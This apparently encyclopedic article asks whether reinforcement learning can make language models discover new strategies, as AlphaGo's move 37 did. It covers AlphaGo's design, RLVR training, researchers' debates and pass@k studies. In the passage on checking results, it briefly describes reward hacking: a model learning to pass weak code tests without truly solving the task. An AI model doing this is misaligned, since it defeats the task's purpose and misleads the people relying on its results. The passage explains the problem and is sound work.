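# Can reinforcement learning on language models discover new strategies, as AlphaGo did with move 37?

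## What move 37 was, and how reinforcement learning is used on language models

On 10 March 2016, the computer program AlphaGo played move 37 in a game of Go against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, had built the program partly by reinforcement learning (RL), a form of trial-and-error training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake but later admired it. AI researchers now use "move 37" as shorthand for a machine discovering a good idea that people had overlooked. They disagree about whether RL can lead language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to similar discoveries or only makes them better at using what they learned from human text.

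### The move and its reception

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo played Black in the second game of a five-game match in Seoul. Move 37, counting both players' moves, was AlphaGo's shoulder hit. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side away from the edge, to press it toward the edge. The move is common, but players normally use it against a stone on the third line from the edge. AlphaGo played on the fifth line against a stone on the fourth, which conventional wisdom said would give the opponent too much secure territory along the side.

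Michael Redmond, who holds the top professional rank and was commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, because he assumed somebody had relayed the move wrongly. He told the American Go E-Journal the next day that the move "really took me by surprise". Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, needed about ten seconds to see how the stone worked with the black stones already on the board. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply. He resigned the game after 211 moves and lost the match 4–1.

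Later assessments differ on how much the move mattered. A retrospective on Google Arts & Culture says it went against "all conventional teaching". In *From games to biology and beyond*, Demis Hassabis (2026), who leads Google DeepMind, calls it decisive because the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it about a hundred moves later. Analysis with stronger Go programs suggests the move mattered less. KataGo, a free program that plays well above human level, barely changes its estimate of who is winning across move 37 and the moves just after it, and it rates Lee's reply as sound. KataGo does favour the move, though in the analysis in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), it would have made one other exchange before playing on the same point. An Younggil, another professional, found the shoulder hit "rare and intriguing" but reserved the word "brilliant" for moves 151, 157 and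 159. Move 37 was very good and startling, but "decisive" is probably too strong.

### How AlphaGo chose it

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The version that played Lee Sedol had much the same design, with larger networks.

DeepMind first trained a neural network to imitate human players, using 30 million positions from games between people on an online server. The network learned to predict the human expert's next move 57% of the time in positions it had not seen. Such a network is called a policy, meaning the set of probabilities a system uses to choose its next move. DeepMind then used RL to train a copy of the policy. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the training made the winner's moves more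 probable and the loser's less probable. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

The third component was a value network, which takes a board position and puts out one number, the expected result of the game. Its training data were another 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the RL policy had played against itself. (For the match with Lee, the team used games that the whole program had played against itself, and repeated the cycle several times.)

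At the board, AlphaGo combined these parts in a tree search, which plays out many possible continuations before it commits to a move. At every branch the search follows the move *a* with the highest sum of two terms:

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result so far of the continuations through that move. P is the probability from the policy network, N(s) counts the visits to the position, N(s, a) counts the visits to the move, and c is a constant. AlphaGo scores the position at the end of each continuation with the value network and a fast playout to the end of the game, then uses the score to update Q. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

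An important detail for language models is that the P in the formula came from the imitation network, even though the RL policy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that the imitation network worked better inside the search, presumably because human choices spread over several promising moves while RL concentrates on the single best one.

The famous figure of one in ten thousand is a probability of this kind, since by Google's account it was the chance that a human would play move 37. The search can still reach a move with so low a prior. Suppose, in round numbers, that the favourite has P = 0.3 and has received all 10,000 visits so far. Its second term is then about 0.003c. A move with P = 0.0001 and no visits has a second term of 0.01c, more than three times as large, so the search will try it unless its Q is clearly worse. If the first results are good, its Q rises and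 it gets more visits. This fits what one of the programmers told Redmond, that the move lay at the edge of the search and that the analysis of variations then raised it to first place.

The good results for move 37 probably came from the value network. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues from the published design that they must have, since the fast playouts also imitated human play and only the value network had learned from self-play. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because a playout by a weak imitator can also end in a win. If it is right, AlphaGo learned from human games which moves to consider, with move 37 ranked near the bottom, and learned through RL to judge where a move would lead. The search combined the two during the game without changing any of the networks.

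A successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and Google DeepMind (2017) described it as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". It started from random play and trained its network to reproduce the choices of its own search, so the moves that search found in one round became the network's first guesses in the next. Much of its strength still came from search. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the network alone reached 3,055 and the network with search reached 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the program that beat Lee. KataGo also learned by self-play, and one of its recent networks gives move 37 a probability of about a quarter before any search begins. Training can evidently make a policy likely to choose a strategy it once would almost never have chosen, provided that something finds the strategy first.

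### What Go players learned

Lee said afterwards that AlphaGo had made him "question human creativity". *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined whether professionals changed their play. It analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning and what the chance would have been after KataGo's own preferred move. The smaller the gap, the higher the move scored for quality. A game scored higher for novelty the earlier it reached a sequence of moves absent from all earlier games in the data.

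The quality of Go players' moves had stayed comparatively flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored on average 0.61 points below other moves on the quality index. Afterwards, the gap shrank to about 0.09 points.

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether professionals had improved only by memorising the computer's moves, and found that memory alone could not explain the gain. The roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games have left every known sequence by move 21. Replies to an opponent who had just strayed from the computer's line improved too. The study cannot isolate a cause, because it compares one period with another and has no group of professionals unaffected by AI. Strong programs also became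 available for home study in 2017, and daily practice with them seems a more likely source of the gain than move 37 itself.

### The same idea on a language model

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across trillions of words of mostly human-made text. The result, called the base model, is a policy in the same sense as AlphaGo's imitation network, with tokens in place of moves.

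The debate concerns a kind of RL called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and gives the reward. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, the model writes a group of answers, say 16, each with its reasoning. The answers differ because the model draws every token at random according to its probabilities. The program gives 1 to each answer with the right result and 0 to the others. If four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so a right answer is 0.75 above the average and a wrong one is 0.25 below it. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make every token in the four right answers slightly more probable and every token in the other twelve slightly less probable. The process repeats with the updated model and new problems, often for thousands of rounds. This version, which scores each answer against its own group,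 is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024.

All of this serves to raise one quantity, the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x ∼ D and y ∼ π_θ(· | x)

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a problem from the training set D, y is an answer to x from the policy π_θ, and r is the checker's reward. Many developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

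The formula uses only answers that the model itself writes. If all 16 are wrong, each answer's reward equals the group average, and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round. This kind of RL therefore needs the model to succeed occasionally, and optimists and sceptics disagree mainly about how much that limits it.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's RL policy with nearly the same update. That network's suggestions worked less well in the search than those of the network trained to imitate human moves. The usual RLVR recipe reproduces this one stage of AlphaGo and leaves out the value network and the tree search that found move 37 during the game. Exceptions include DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design.

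Go also differs from a language model's tasks in that learning can start from random play. AlphaGo first learned from human games, but AlphaGo Zero showed that this wasn't necessary, because even two random players finish a game and one of them wins. Every game gives a signal, and the opponent improves along with the learner. A language model that produced random tokens would almost never write a correct proof, so it has to start from human text, and it picks up human habits of thought as well as human knowledge.

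Go also differs from most language tasks in how reliably results can be checked. The rules of Go determine the winner of any finished game without error and with very little computation. Mathematics comes close when the model writes its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Checks on ordinary code are weaker, since a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong. A model in training may learn to exploit this gap, which is a form of reward hacking (earning the reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task). No comparably reliable check exists for a research plan or a legal argument, so developers have to rely on ratings from people or from another model.

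### Four meanings of "novel"

Much of the quarrel over machine discovery comes from one word doing several jobs. A solution is *new to the model* if the base model would not produce it within a realistic number of attempts. By this standard move 37 is a borderline case. Ten thousand draws from a policy that gives it one chance in ten thousand would include it at least once with a probability of about 63%, and what the imitation network lacked was any means of telling that this draw was the good one. (Researchers put the same question to language models with a measure named pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.)

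A result is *new to the record* if no human had published it before. This standard is demanding in mathematics but easy to meet in Go, where nearly every professional game differs from all earlier recorded games by move 21.

Most people who bring up move 37 mean that it was *surprising to experts*. Surprise depends as much on what the experts expected as on what the machine did, and it fades once they have adjusted. Humans can also play surprising moves. Google gave Lee's own move 78 in game 4, the only game he won, the same odds as move 37, one in ten thousand.

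The most demanding sense is *a new concept or question*, one that changes what people work on. Move 37 was an answer to a problem already defined by the rules of Go, and Hassabis places true invention a step beyond it. His test would be whether a machine could invent a game as deep and elegant as Go.

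## Who expects discovery from reinforcement learning, and who doubts it

Researchers disagree about how much of RL's success in Go carries over to language models, though few deny that it found new strategies there. Some of the people most confident in RL are among the harshest critics of language models, and some critics of today's RL expect a better form of it to work. Many of the best-known doubts date from 2025 or earlier, before AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026.

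### The case for RL on top of language models

The fullest argument for discovery through RL comes from David Silver and Richard Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Silver led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found the field of RL. They argue that imitating people can bring a system to roughly human competence, but that it can't learn an undiscovered theorem from existing text, and that developers will soon have used most of the text that could improve a strong model. A system that acts and observes the results, they say, generates its own data, which improve as the system does.

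Silver and Sutton's central point is that a system trained on human ratings cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate, which limits its performance. Developers commonly train chatbots this way, by having a person read two answers and pick the better one. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement", because the rater decides before anyone has tried the advice. A professional who graded AlphaGo's moves one at a time would probably have marked down move 37, and training on those grades would have made such moves rarer.

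AlphaGo's reward came from the result of the game. Silver and Sutton call this kind of reward grounded, meaning that it measures the consequences of an action. A person can provide a grounded reward by eating a cake and reporting how it tastes, but an expert who rates the recipe without trying the cake is prejudging it. The reward for a health assistant might combine resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and the reward for a system that designs materials might be their measured strength.

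Their main evidence from mathematics is AlphaProof, which in 2024 became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, and its RL algorithm then generated about 100 million more by trying steps in a proof checker. The figures show how far a system can go beyond its human examples when proofs are easy to check, but the problems still came largely from people. According to DeepMind, a language model translated around a million existing problems into formal language for AlphaProof to practise on.

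Silver and Sutton also argue from history. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. A model that only imitates today's reasoning will inherit today's mistakes, so it too needs a way to detect them.

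In 2025 the two authors wrote that the transition "may have already started" with language models, and they cited DeepSeek's success in training one to reason by rewarding correct answers. They thought existing technology, with the right algorithms, already gave a strong enough foundation.

The argument about rewards is convincing but incomplete. A proof checker will accept a proof that no human would have thought promising, but the system still has to find one before it can learn from it. Outside mathematics and code, grounded rewards are also slow to arrive and easy to choose badly. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that nobody can complete a drug trial overnight. They suggest letting users' satisfaction adjust the reward over time, to keep a system from pursuing a badly chosen measure. This would reintroduce human judgement, although people would be judging outcomes instead of proposals.

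Hassabis shares the optimism. In interviews over several years, he has described three levels of creativity. Interpolation blends known examples, as when a program draws a new cat after seeing a million pictures of cats. Extrapolation goes beyond the examples but stays within a given framework, and he puts move 37 at this level. Invention creates the framework itself, and his test for it is devising a game like Go. As another test, he has suggested giving a system only what people knew in about 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

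In March 2026, before that year's major proofs, Hassabis wrote that he expected progress from combining Google's Gemini models with AlphaGo's search and planning methods and with specialised tools. By his own scale, the fame of the conjectures would not be enough to make those proofs count as invention, because people had posed the questions. A proof that introduced a new theory might come closer.

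OpenAI's leaders have made more specific forecasts. When the company released o3 and o4-mini, two models it had trained to reason with RL, in April 2025, its president Greg Brockman said top scientists were telling OpenAI that the models "produce legitimately good and useful novel ideas". RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) responded to this claim by warning that experts may struggle to agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would probably bring systems able to work out novel insights. In mathematics, such systems did arrive that year. In these statements, neither man distinguished the contribution of RL from that of larger models, longer searches or human guidance.

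### The case for RL without language models

Sutton is now better known for criticizing language models than for the hopeful passage about them in the 2025 essay. In June 2025 he told an audience in Singapore that the world would come to see language models as a "momentary fixation", according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he still called them a "dead end" for superintelligence, The Tech (2026) reported.

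Part of Sutton's objection concerns goals. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, he argued that predicting the next token is not a goal in any serious sense, because the prediction does not change the world that the model is predicting. Without a goal, a system has no standard for judging one action better than another, so it cannot learn from its actions. One reply is that RLVR supplies a goal, which is to get the right answer. Sutton largely accepted this for mathematics, where he agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He doubted that it helps with the physical and social world, whose workings a system has to learn by experience.

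The rest of Sutton's objection is about when learning happens. A developer trains a language model, freezes its weights and releases it. The model can use what a user tells it within a conversation, but in Sutton's words "the weights never change". His former student Khurram Javed, interviewed with him in Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), accepts training a model on human data first but objects that it stops learning once people start to use it.

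Both men reject the common proposal to make up for the shortage of human text by having programs generate more data. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Engineers could train the drone in a simulator, but they would first have to work out which features of echolocation matter. A drone that learned from its own flights would not need them to do this. Sutton adds that any simulator is tiny compared with the real world, which includes other people's minds.

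The technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which updating a neural network on one new example after another damages what it learned before. Sutton thinks developers can solve the problem by giving every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change when the network trains on something new, and by continually adding units with random weights and keeping the useful ones. Javed does not think developers could apply this to an existing language model. He thinks they would have to train a new one from the start, so that it learned how to learn along with everything else.

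In a June 2026 speech, summarised in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton said that discovery requires a system to produce variations, evaluate them and keep the good ones. In his view, a plain language model does only the first step. Some of its outputs may be new and valuable, but it cannot tell which, so it loses them. The systems he considers capable of "true creativity and true discovery" include AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code, a programming tool built on a language model. He included Claude Code because it can run its code and see whether it works.

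That concession brings him much closer to the optimists. Since he accepts that a language model with a proof checker can make true discoveries, the mathematical results of 2026 do not contradict him. His reason, given in the Sequoia interview that summer, was that the rules of Go and formal mathematics are known, so a program can work out exactly what each move or proof step leads to. Sutton said that no existing system learns a model of an unfamiliar world and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be counterexamples. The claim is probably too strong, because DeepMind's MuZero, which Silver helped to build, learned to predict the outcomes of its moves in Go and chess without being given the rules, and planned with those predictions. Javed's narrower version, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

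Sutton's main position had not changed by July 2026, but he was more hopeful about the direction of the field. He told reporters in Shanghai that eight years of focus on human data had disappointed him, and that AI agents were reopening the way to learning from experience (金, 2026, *对话强化学习之父萨顿*). In 2025 he thought superintelligent agents were several decades away, but in July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that artificial general intelligence might take five, ten or twenty years (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*). His timeline may have shortened, though he may not mean the same thing by the two terms.

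Sutton and Silver have each started a company to pursue the idea. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported the launch of Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab in July. The lab eventually aims to build a trillion-parameter model that learns continually on about 20 watts, which Javed calls impossible with current technology. The design, called OaK for "options and knowledge", would let a system set its own subproblems and learn a skill for each. Sutton said in July that nobody could yet build it.

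Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company had raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest first funding round in Europe, and that in September it remained committed to reaching superintelligence through RL. Silver told WIRED, in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, that he expected the attempt to reach superintelligence through language models to fail. He called human data "a kind of fossil fuel" that had provided a shortcut, and compared systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel.

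This clearly departs from the 2025 essay, in which Silver and Sutton held up AlphaProof, a system that began with human proofs, as a model for the future. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a system with no pretraining and no human data, which learns "in a world built to teach it". They invested in the company, so their account of its prospects deserves some caution, but the plan they describe matches Silver's public statements. The plan would repeat the step from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero on a far larger scale.

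It is doubtful that this step can be repeated. Outside games like Go, random behaviour rarely earns any reward, so Ineffable needs an environment where an untrained system sometimes succeeds and the tasks gradually get harder. People have to build that environment or find a way for the system to generate it. If they build it, Sutton and Javed's objection to simulators applies. The two companies both distrust human data, but they may well disagree about where experience should come from.

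### The case that today's RL is too weak

Early in 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on X that surprising moves like AlphaGo's come only from large-scale RL, not from imitating experts. But on the Dwarkesh Podcast that October, he complained that language models learn very little from each attempt under the usual RL method, which he called "sucking supervision through a straw".

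Suppose a model writes 10,000 words of reasoning on a mathematics problem. It spends the first 3,000 on an approach that cannot work, abandons it, starts again and reaches the right answer. The checker returns a single verdict, and training makes every token more likely, including those in the 3,000 wasted words. If the model had reasoned well for 9,900 words and then made a mistake in the final calculation, training would have made all the good reasoning less likely. A person would instead review the work to see which parts had helped.

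Information theory gives a rough measure of the problem. When a model succeeds with probability *p*, the verdict on one attempt carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At one success in four, this comes to about 0.8 bits for the whole 10,000 words. At one success in a thousand, it is about 0.01 bits. In pretraining, a text of that length would give the model some 13,000 separate predictions to correct. The comparison flatters pretraining, since most of what a model learns from a text has no bearing on whether a proof works. Still, it shows that RL learns most slowly on problems the model almost never solves, and those are the ones where a discovery would be most interesting.

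Two points still favor reinforcement learning. First, the noise partly averages out over many attempts, because useless detours turn up more often in failures than in successes. The method is therefore wasteful but still pushes the model in the right direction, and Karpathy himself said that earlier methods were much worse. Second, a discovery needs only one success. If a model finds a proof once in 10,000 attempts and a checker confirms it, mathematicians have the proof even if the model learned nothing from finding it.

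Yann LeCun, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's match. He compared intelligence to a cake in which RL was only the cherry, because a reward gives the learner a few bits of information now and then. Most of the cake was learning to predict the world from raw observation. Language models seemed to fit this description, since they were trained mostly by prediction, with a little RL at the end, but LeCun thinks text is the wrong thing to predict. He has often pointed out that a four-year-old has seen about as much data as a large language model has read, some 10¹⁴ bytes. He left Meta to found a company that builds models of the physical world, and 金 quotes Sutton counting it among the companies that now focus on learning from experience.

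LeCun also argued that language models inevitably go wrong in long answers. If each token has an independent chance *e* of leading to an irreparable error, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand and 10,000 tokens, that is about one in 22,000. These assumptions fail for current models, which often backtrack after a mistake and can use a checker to reject a bad proof and try again. The long, computer-checked proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against this argument. They are much weaker evidence against his claim that models can learn too little about the physical world from text.

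Ilya Sutskever's doubts are about generalisation, meaning how well a system copes with situations unlike its training. Sutskever was one of the researchers behind AlphaGo, co-founded OpenAI, and now runs Safe Superintelligence. At a conference in December 2024, he said that pretraining as the field knew it would end because there is only one internet to supply the data. He compared this data to fossil fuel, and Silver later used the same comparison.

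In November 2025, again on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever said that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He said the second would probably have the better career, and that today's models resemble the first. He suggested that developers choose training tasks with the tests used to judge the model in mind, which would explain why a model can excel at those tests yet alternate between the same two bugs in a user's program.

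Sutskever discussed possible remedies for RL's weaknesses, including a value function, which judges how well an attempt is going before it ends, as AlphaGo's value network did. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows that something went wrong without finishing the game. Sutskever suggested that emotions may act as a value function for people, and mentioned a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could then barely make decisions. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* objects that the damage may also have impaired the man's thinking. The case is weak evidence about emotions, but the argument for value functions does not depend on it.

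Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has made the argument about generalisation the longest. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he argued that standard neural networks do well on cases close to their training examples but fail on cases unlike them, because they do not learn rules that hold for every input. He wants systems that combine networks with explicit symbols and logic. In 2018 he argued that even AlphaGo Zero did not learn from a blank slate, because DeepMind had built in the tree search by hand. By that reasoning, a language model that works with a proof checker is also a hybrid, and its successes do not show that training on text and rewards would be enough on its own.

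Karpathy, Sutskever, LeCun and Marcus all expressed the doubts described here before the proofs of 2026. Those results make it very hard to argue that systems built on language models cannot produce new mathematics. They are weaker evidence against the claims that RL is inefficient or that ability in mathematics is a poor guide to ability elsewhere, because mathematical work can be checked unusually well and developers train heavily on mathematics.

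### Where the views part

These researchers disagree about two factual questions. The first is whether RL gives a language model abilities that its base model lacked, or only makes it more reliable at things the base model could already do occasionally. If RL only improves reliability, Karpathy's straw and Silver's ceiling are serious limits. The second is whether the discoveries credited to AI had been recorded before, and how much of each is due to RL rather than to search, proof checkers, knowledge from pretraining or the people who guided the work.

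## Whether the training adds abilities or sharpens existing ones

To find out whether RL has added an ability, researchers usually give the trained model and its base model many attempts at the same problems. They then compare pass@k, the share of the problems that each model solves at least once in k tries. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt will solve it at least once in k attempts with probability

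1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At a large k, such as 256, the measure shows how many problems lie within the model's reach at all.

RL can make a model more accurate on a single attempt while reducing the range of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problems A and B 1% of the time each, so that its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is about 92%. After RL, it solves A 80% of the time and B never. Its pass@1 has risen to 40%, but its pass@256 has fallen to 50% because it can no longer solve B. The base model overtakes the trained one at about 69 attempts. The trained model is therefore much better for someone who asks once, but the base model is better for someone who can make hundreds of attempts and reliably check the answers.

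### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that real models behave much like this. They tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics they used Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on six sets of problems that ranged from school exercises to the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, in one AIME comparison by nearly 30 points, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then went ahead. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

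The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as their base models. On the 2024 AIME, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. In a longer run of 450 rounds, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. The training made the model more accurate but did not increase the number of problems it could solve within 256 attempts.

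A base model might reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved less than 5% of the time. On a set of school exercises, the base model had at least one correctly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6.

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, did add abilities. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved considerably more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. However, the stronger model already had those abilities, so distillation cannot explain how a model first acquires them.

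### Why RL struggles with what it never samples

The model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, and such groups are common on hard problems. With 16 answers per group, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces a success in about one group in seven. If the model solves it once in 10,000 attempts, that falls to about one group in 625. Meanwhile, the model is learning from easier problems. Because it uses the same weights for every problem, those updates can make the rare solution even rarer, which is how the model can stop solving problem B.

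Yue and colleagues add that pretraining, which makes the search possible, also limits it. Answers very different from those the model usually gives are mostly nonsense, so training penalises them and pushes the model back toward its usual answers.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model normally gives every finite text some probability above zero, so no solution is strictly absent from the base model. A solution can be "new to the model" only in the sense that it was too rare to find in the base model's output, and that depends on how many samples are drawn. If a model fails all 128 attempts at a problem, its success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

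### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Some critics think pass@k overstates the base model's ability. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct. Another language model judged each solution several times. By this measure, the trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of its base model up to K = 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

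Guessing is an especially serious problem on the AIME because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once.

Pass@k on the AIME overstates what base models can do, but that explains only part of the pattern Yue and colleagues found. When they removed 12 AIME problems that looked easy to guess, the curves for the remaining 18 followed a similar pattern. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess rarely passes every test. Wen and colleagues saw no improvement on Minerva, which they attributed to training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Their judge could also make mistakes.

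### New skills from old ones

Better evidence for new abilities comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know what the model has seen. The simplest way for such an ability to appear is for the model to become more reliable at each step of a solution. If a solution needs five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it completes all five only about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵) and will more often than not fail 128 times in a row. At 70% per step, it succeeds 17% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* by training models only on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then giving them problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight. Sharpening single steps had produced what looks like a new ability to solve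 whole problems. However, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations they had already mastered.

RL may also teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model several functions that transform strings of letters, then used RL on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model could then solve combinations it had not seen, including chains longer than any in its RL training, and the skill carried over to a different task. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these gains. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, RL extended a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts only if the model had already seen some two-part examples. This suggests that a model needs some skill at combining before RL can extend it.

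In the most transparent experiment, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, 2026) trained a small model from scratch on an invented grammar whose rules replace a group of letters with one letter. The task was to reduce a long string to one target letter, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter. On harder problems, the step-by-step solution was too long for the space allowed. Given 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of them and none of the 32 hardest. After RL, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

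The model invented shortcuts that combine several steps into one. For example, given one rule that turns "ae" into "c" and another that turns "bc" into "a", it learned to turn "bae" straight into "a". Its pretraining data contained only the single steps. The shortcuts became common thousands of rounds into training, and the model reused them on other problems. The same method worked on Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on a task that involved simplifying logic circuits. This is discovery on a very small scale, since every shortcut follows from rules the model already knew, but a good deal of mathematics also consists of combining known steps into reusable lemmas.

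### Partial credit, curricula and longer training

When a model never sees a success, rewarding partial success can help. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapted a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots into a new programming language, so that no solution could have been in the pretraining text. Qwen3-4B solved none of the puzzles in one family in 128 attempts each, and ordinary RL made no progress. The researchers then rewarded the model for each test its program passed, and after this warm-up they rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 rounds, fewer than 1% of programs succeeded. Then the model suddenly found the key strategy and went on to solve the whole family.

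That result refutes the claim that RL can never go beyond what the base model samples, but it depended heavily on the people who designed the reward. On a separate task, Sun and colleagues' models remained weak on test problems that needed a different kind of solution from those they had practised.

Another remedy is a curriculum, which moves training toward problems at the edge of the model's ability. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. But in each of three cycles, the model was first trained on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems near that edge, so some of the gain may come from distillation.

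Longer training has given mixed results. Nvidia's ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and reported new abilities on some puzzles. Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's developers, later compared a ProRL model with its starting model on 3,404 questions, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each. The trained model solved 48 questions that the starting model did not, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Most of the 48 were outside mathematics. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

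The results also depend on how long training runs and which problems it uses. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), scores at large k fell sharply during the first 160 rounds and then rose slowly. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, while others that had been solvable no longer were, so a flat or falling average can hide new abilities. In the same paper, limiting the updates to the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

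Agents, which act, see the result and act again, are another exception. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that RL-trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as k grew. Their individual steps were no better. In identical situations, the trained agent chose the better action less than half the time. Its advantage was in recovering from mistakes. When the researchers deliberately inserted an error in a programming task, the trained agent still succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the base model. The base model could plausibly have taken each of the trained agent's actions, but it was very unlikely to produce the whole sequence.

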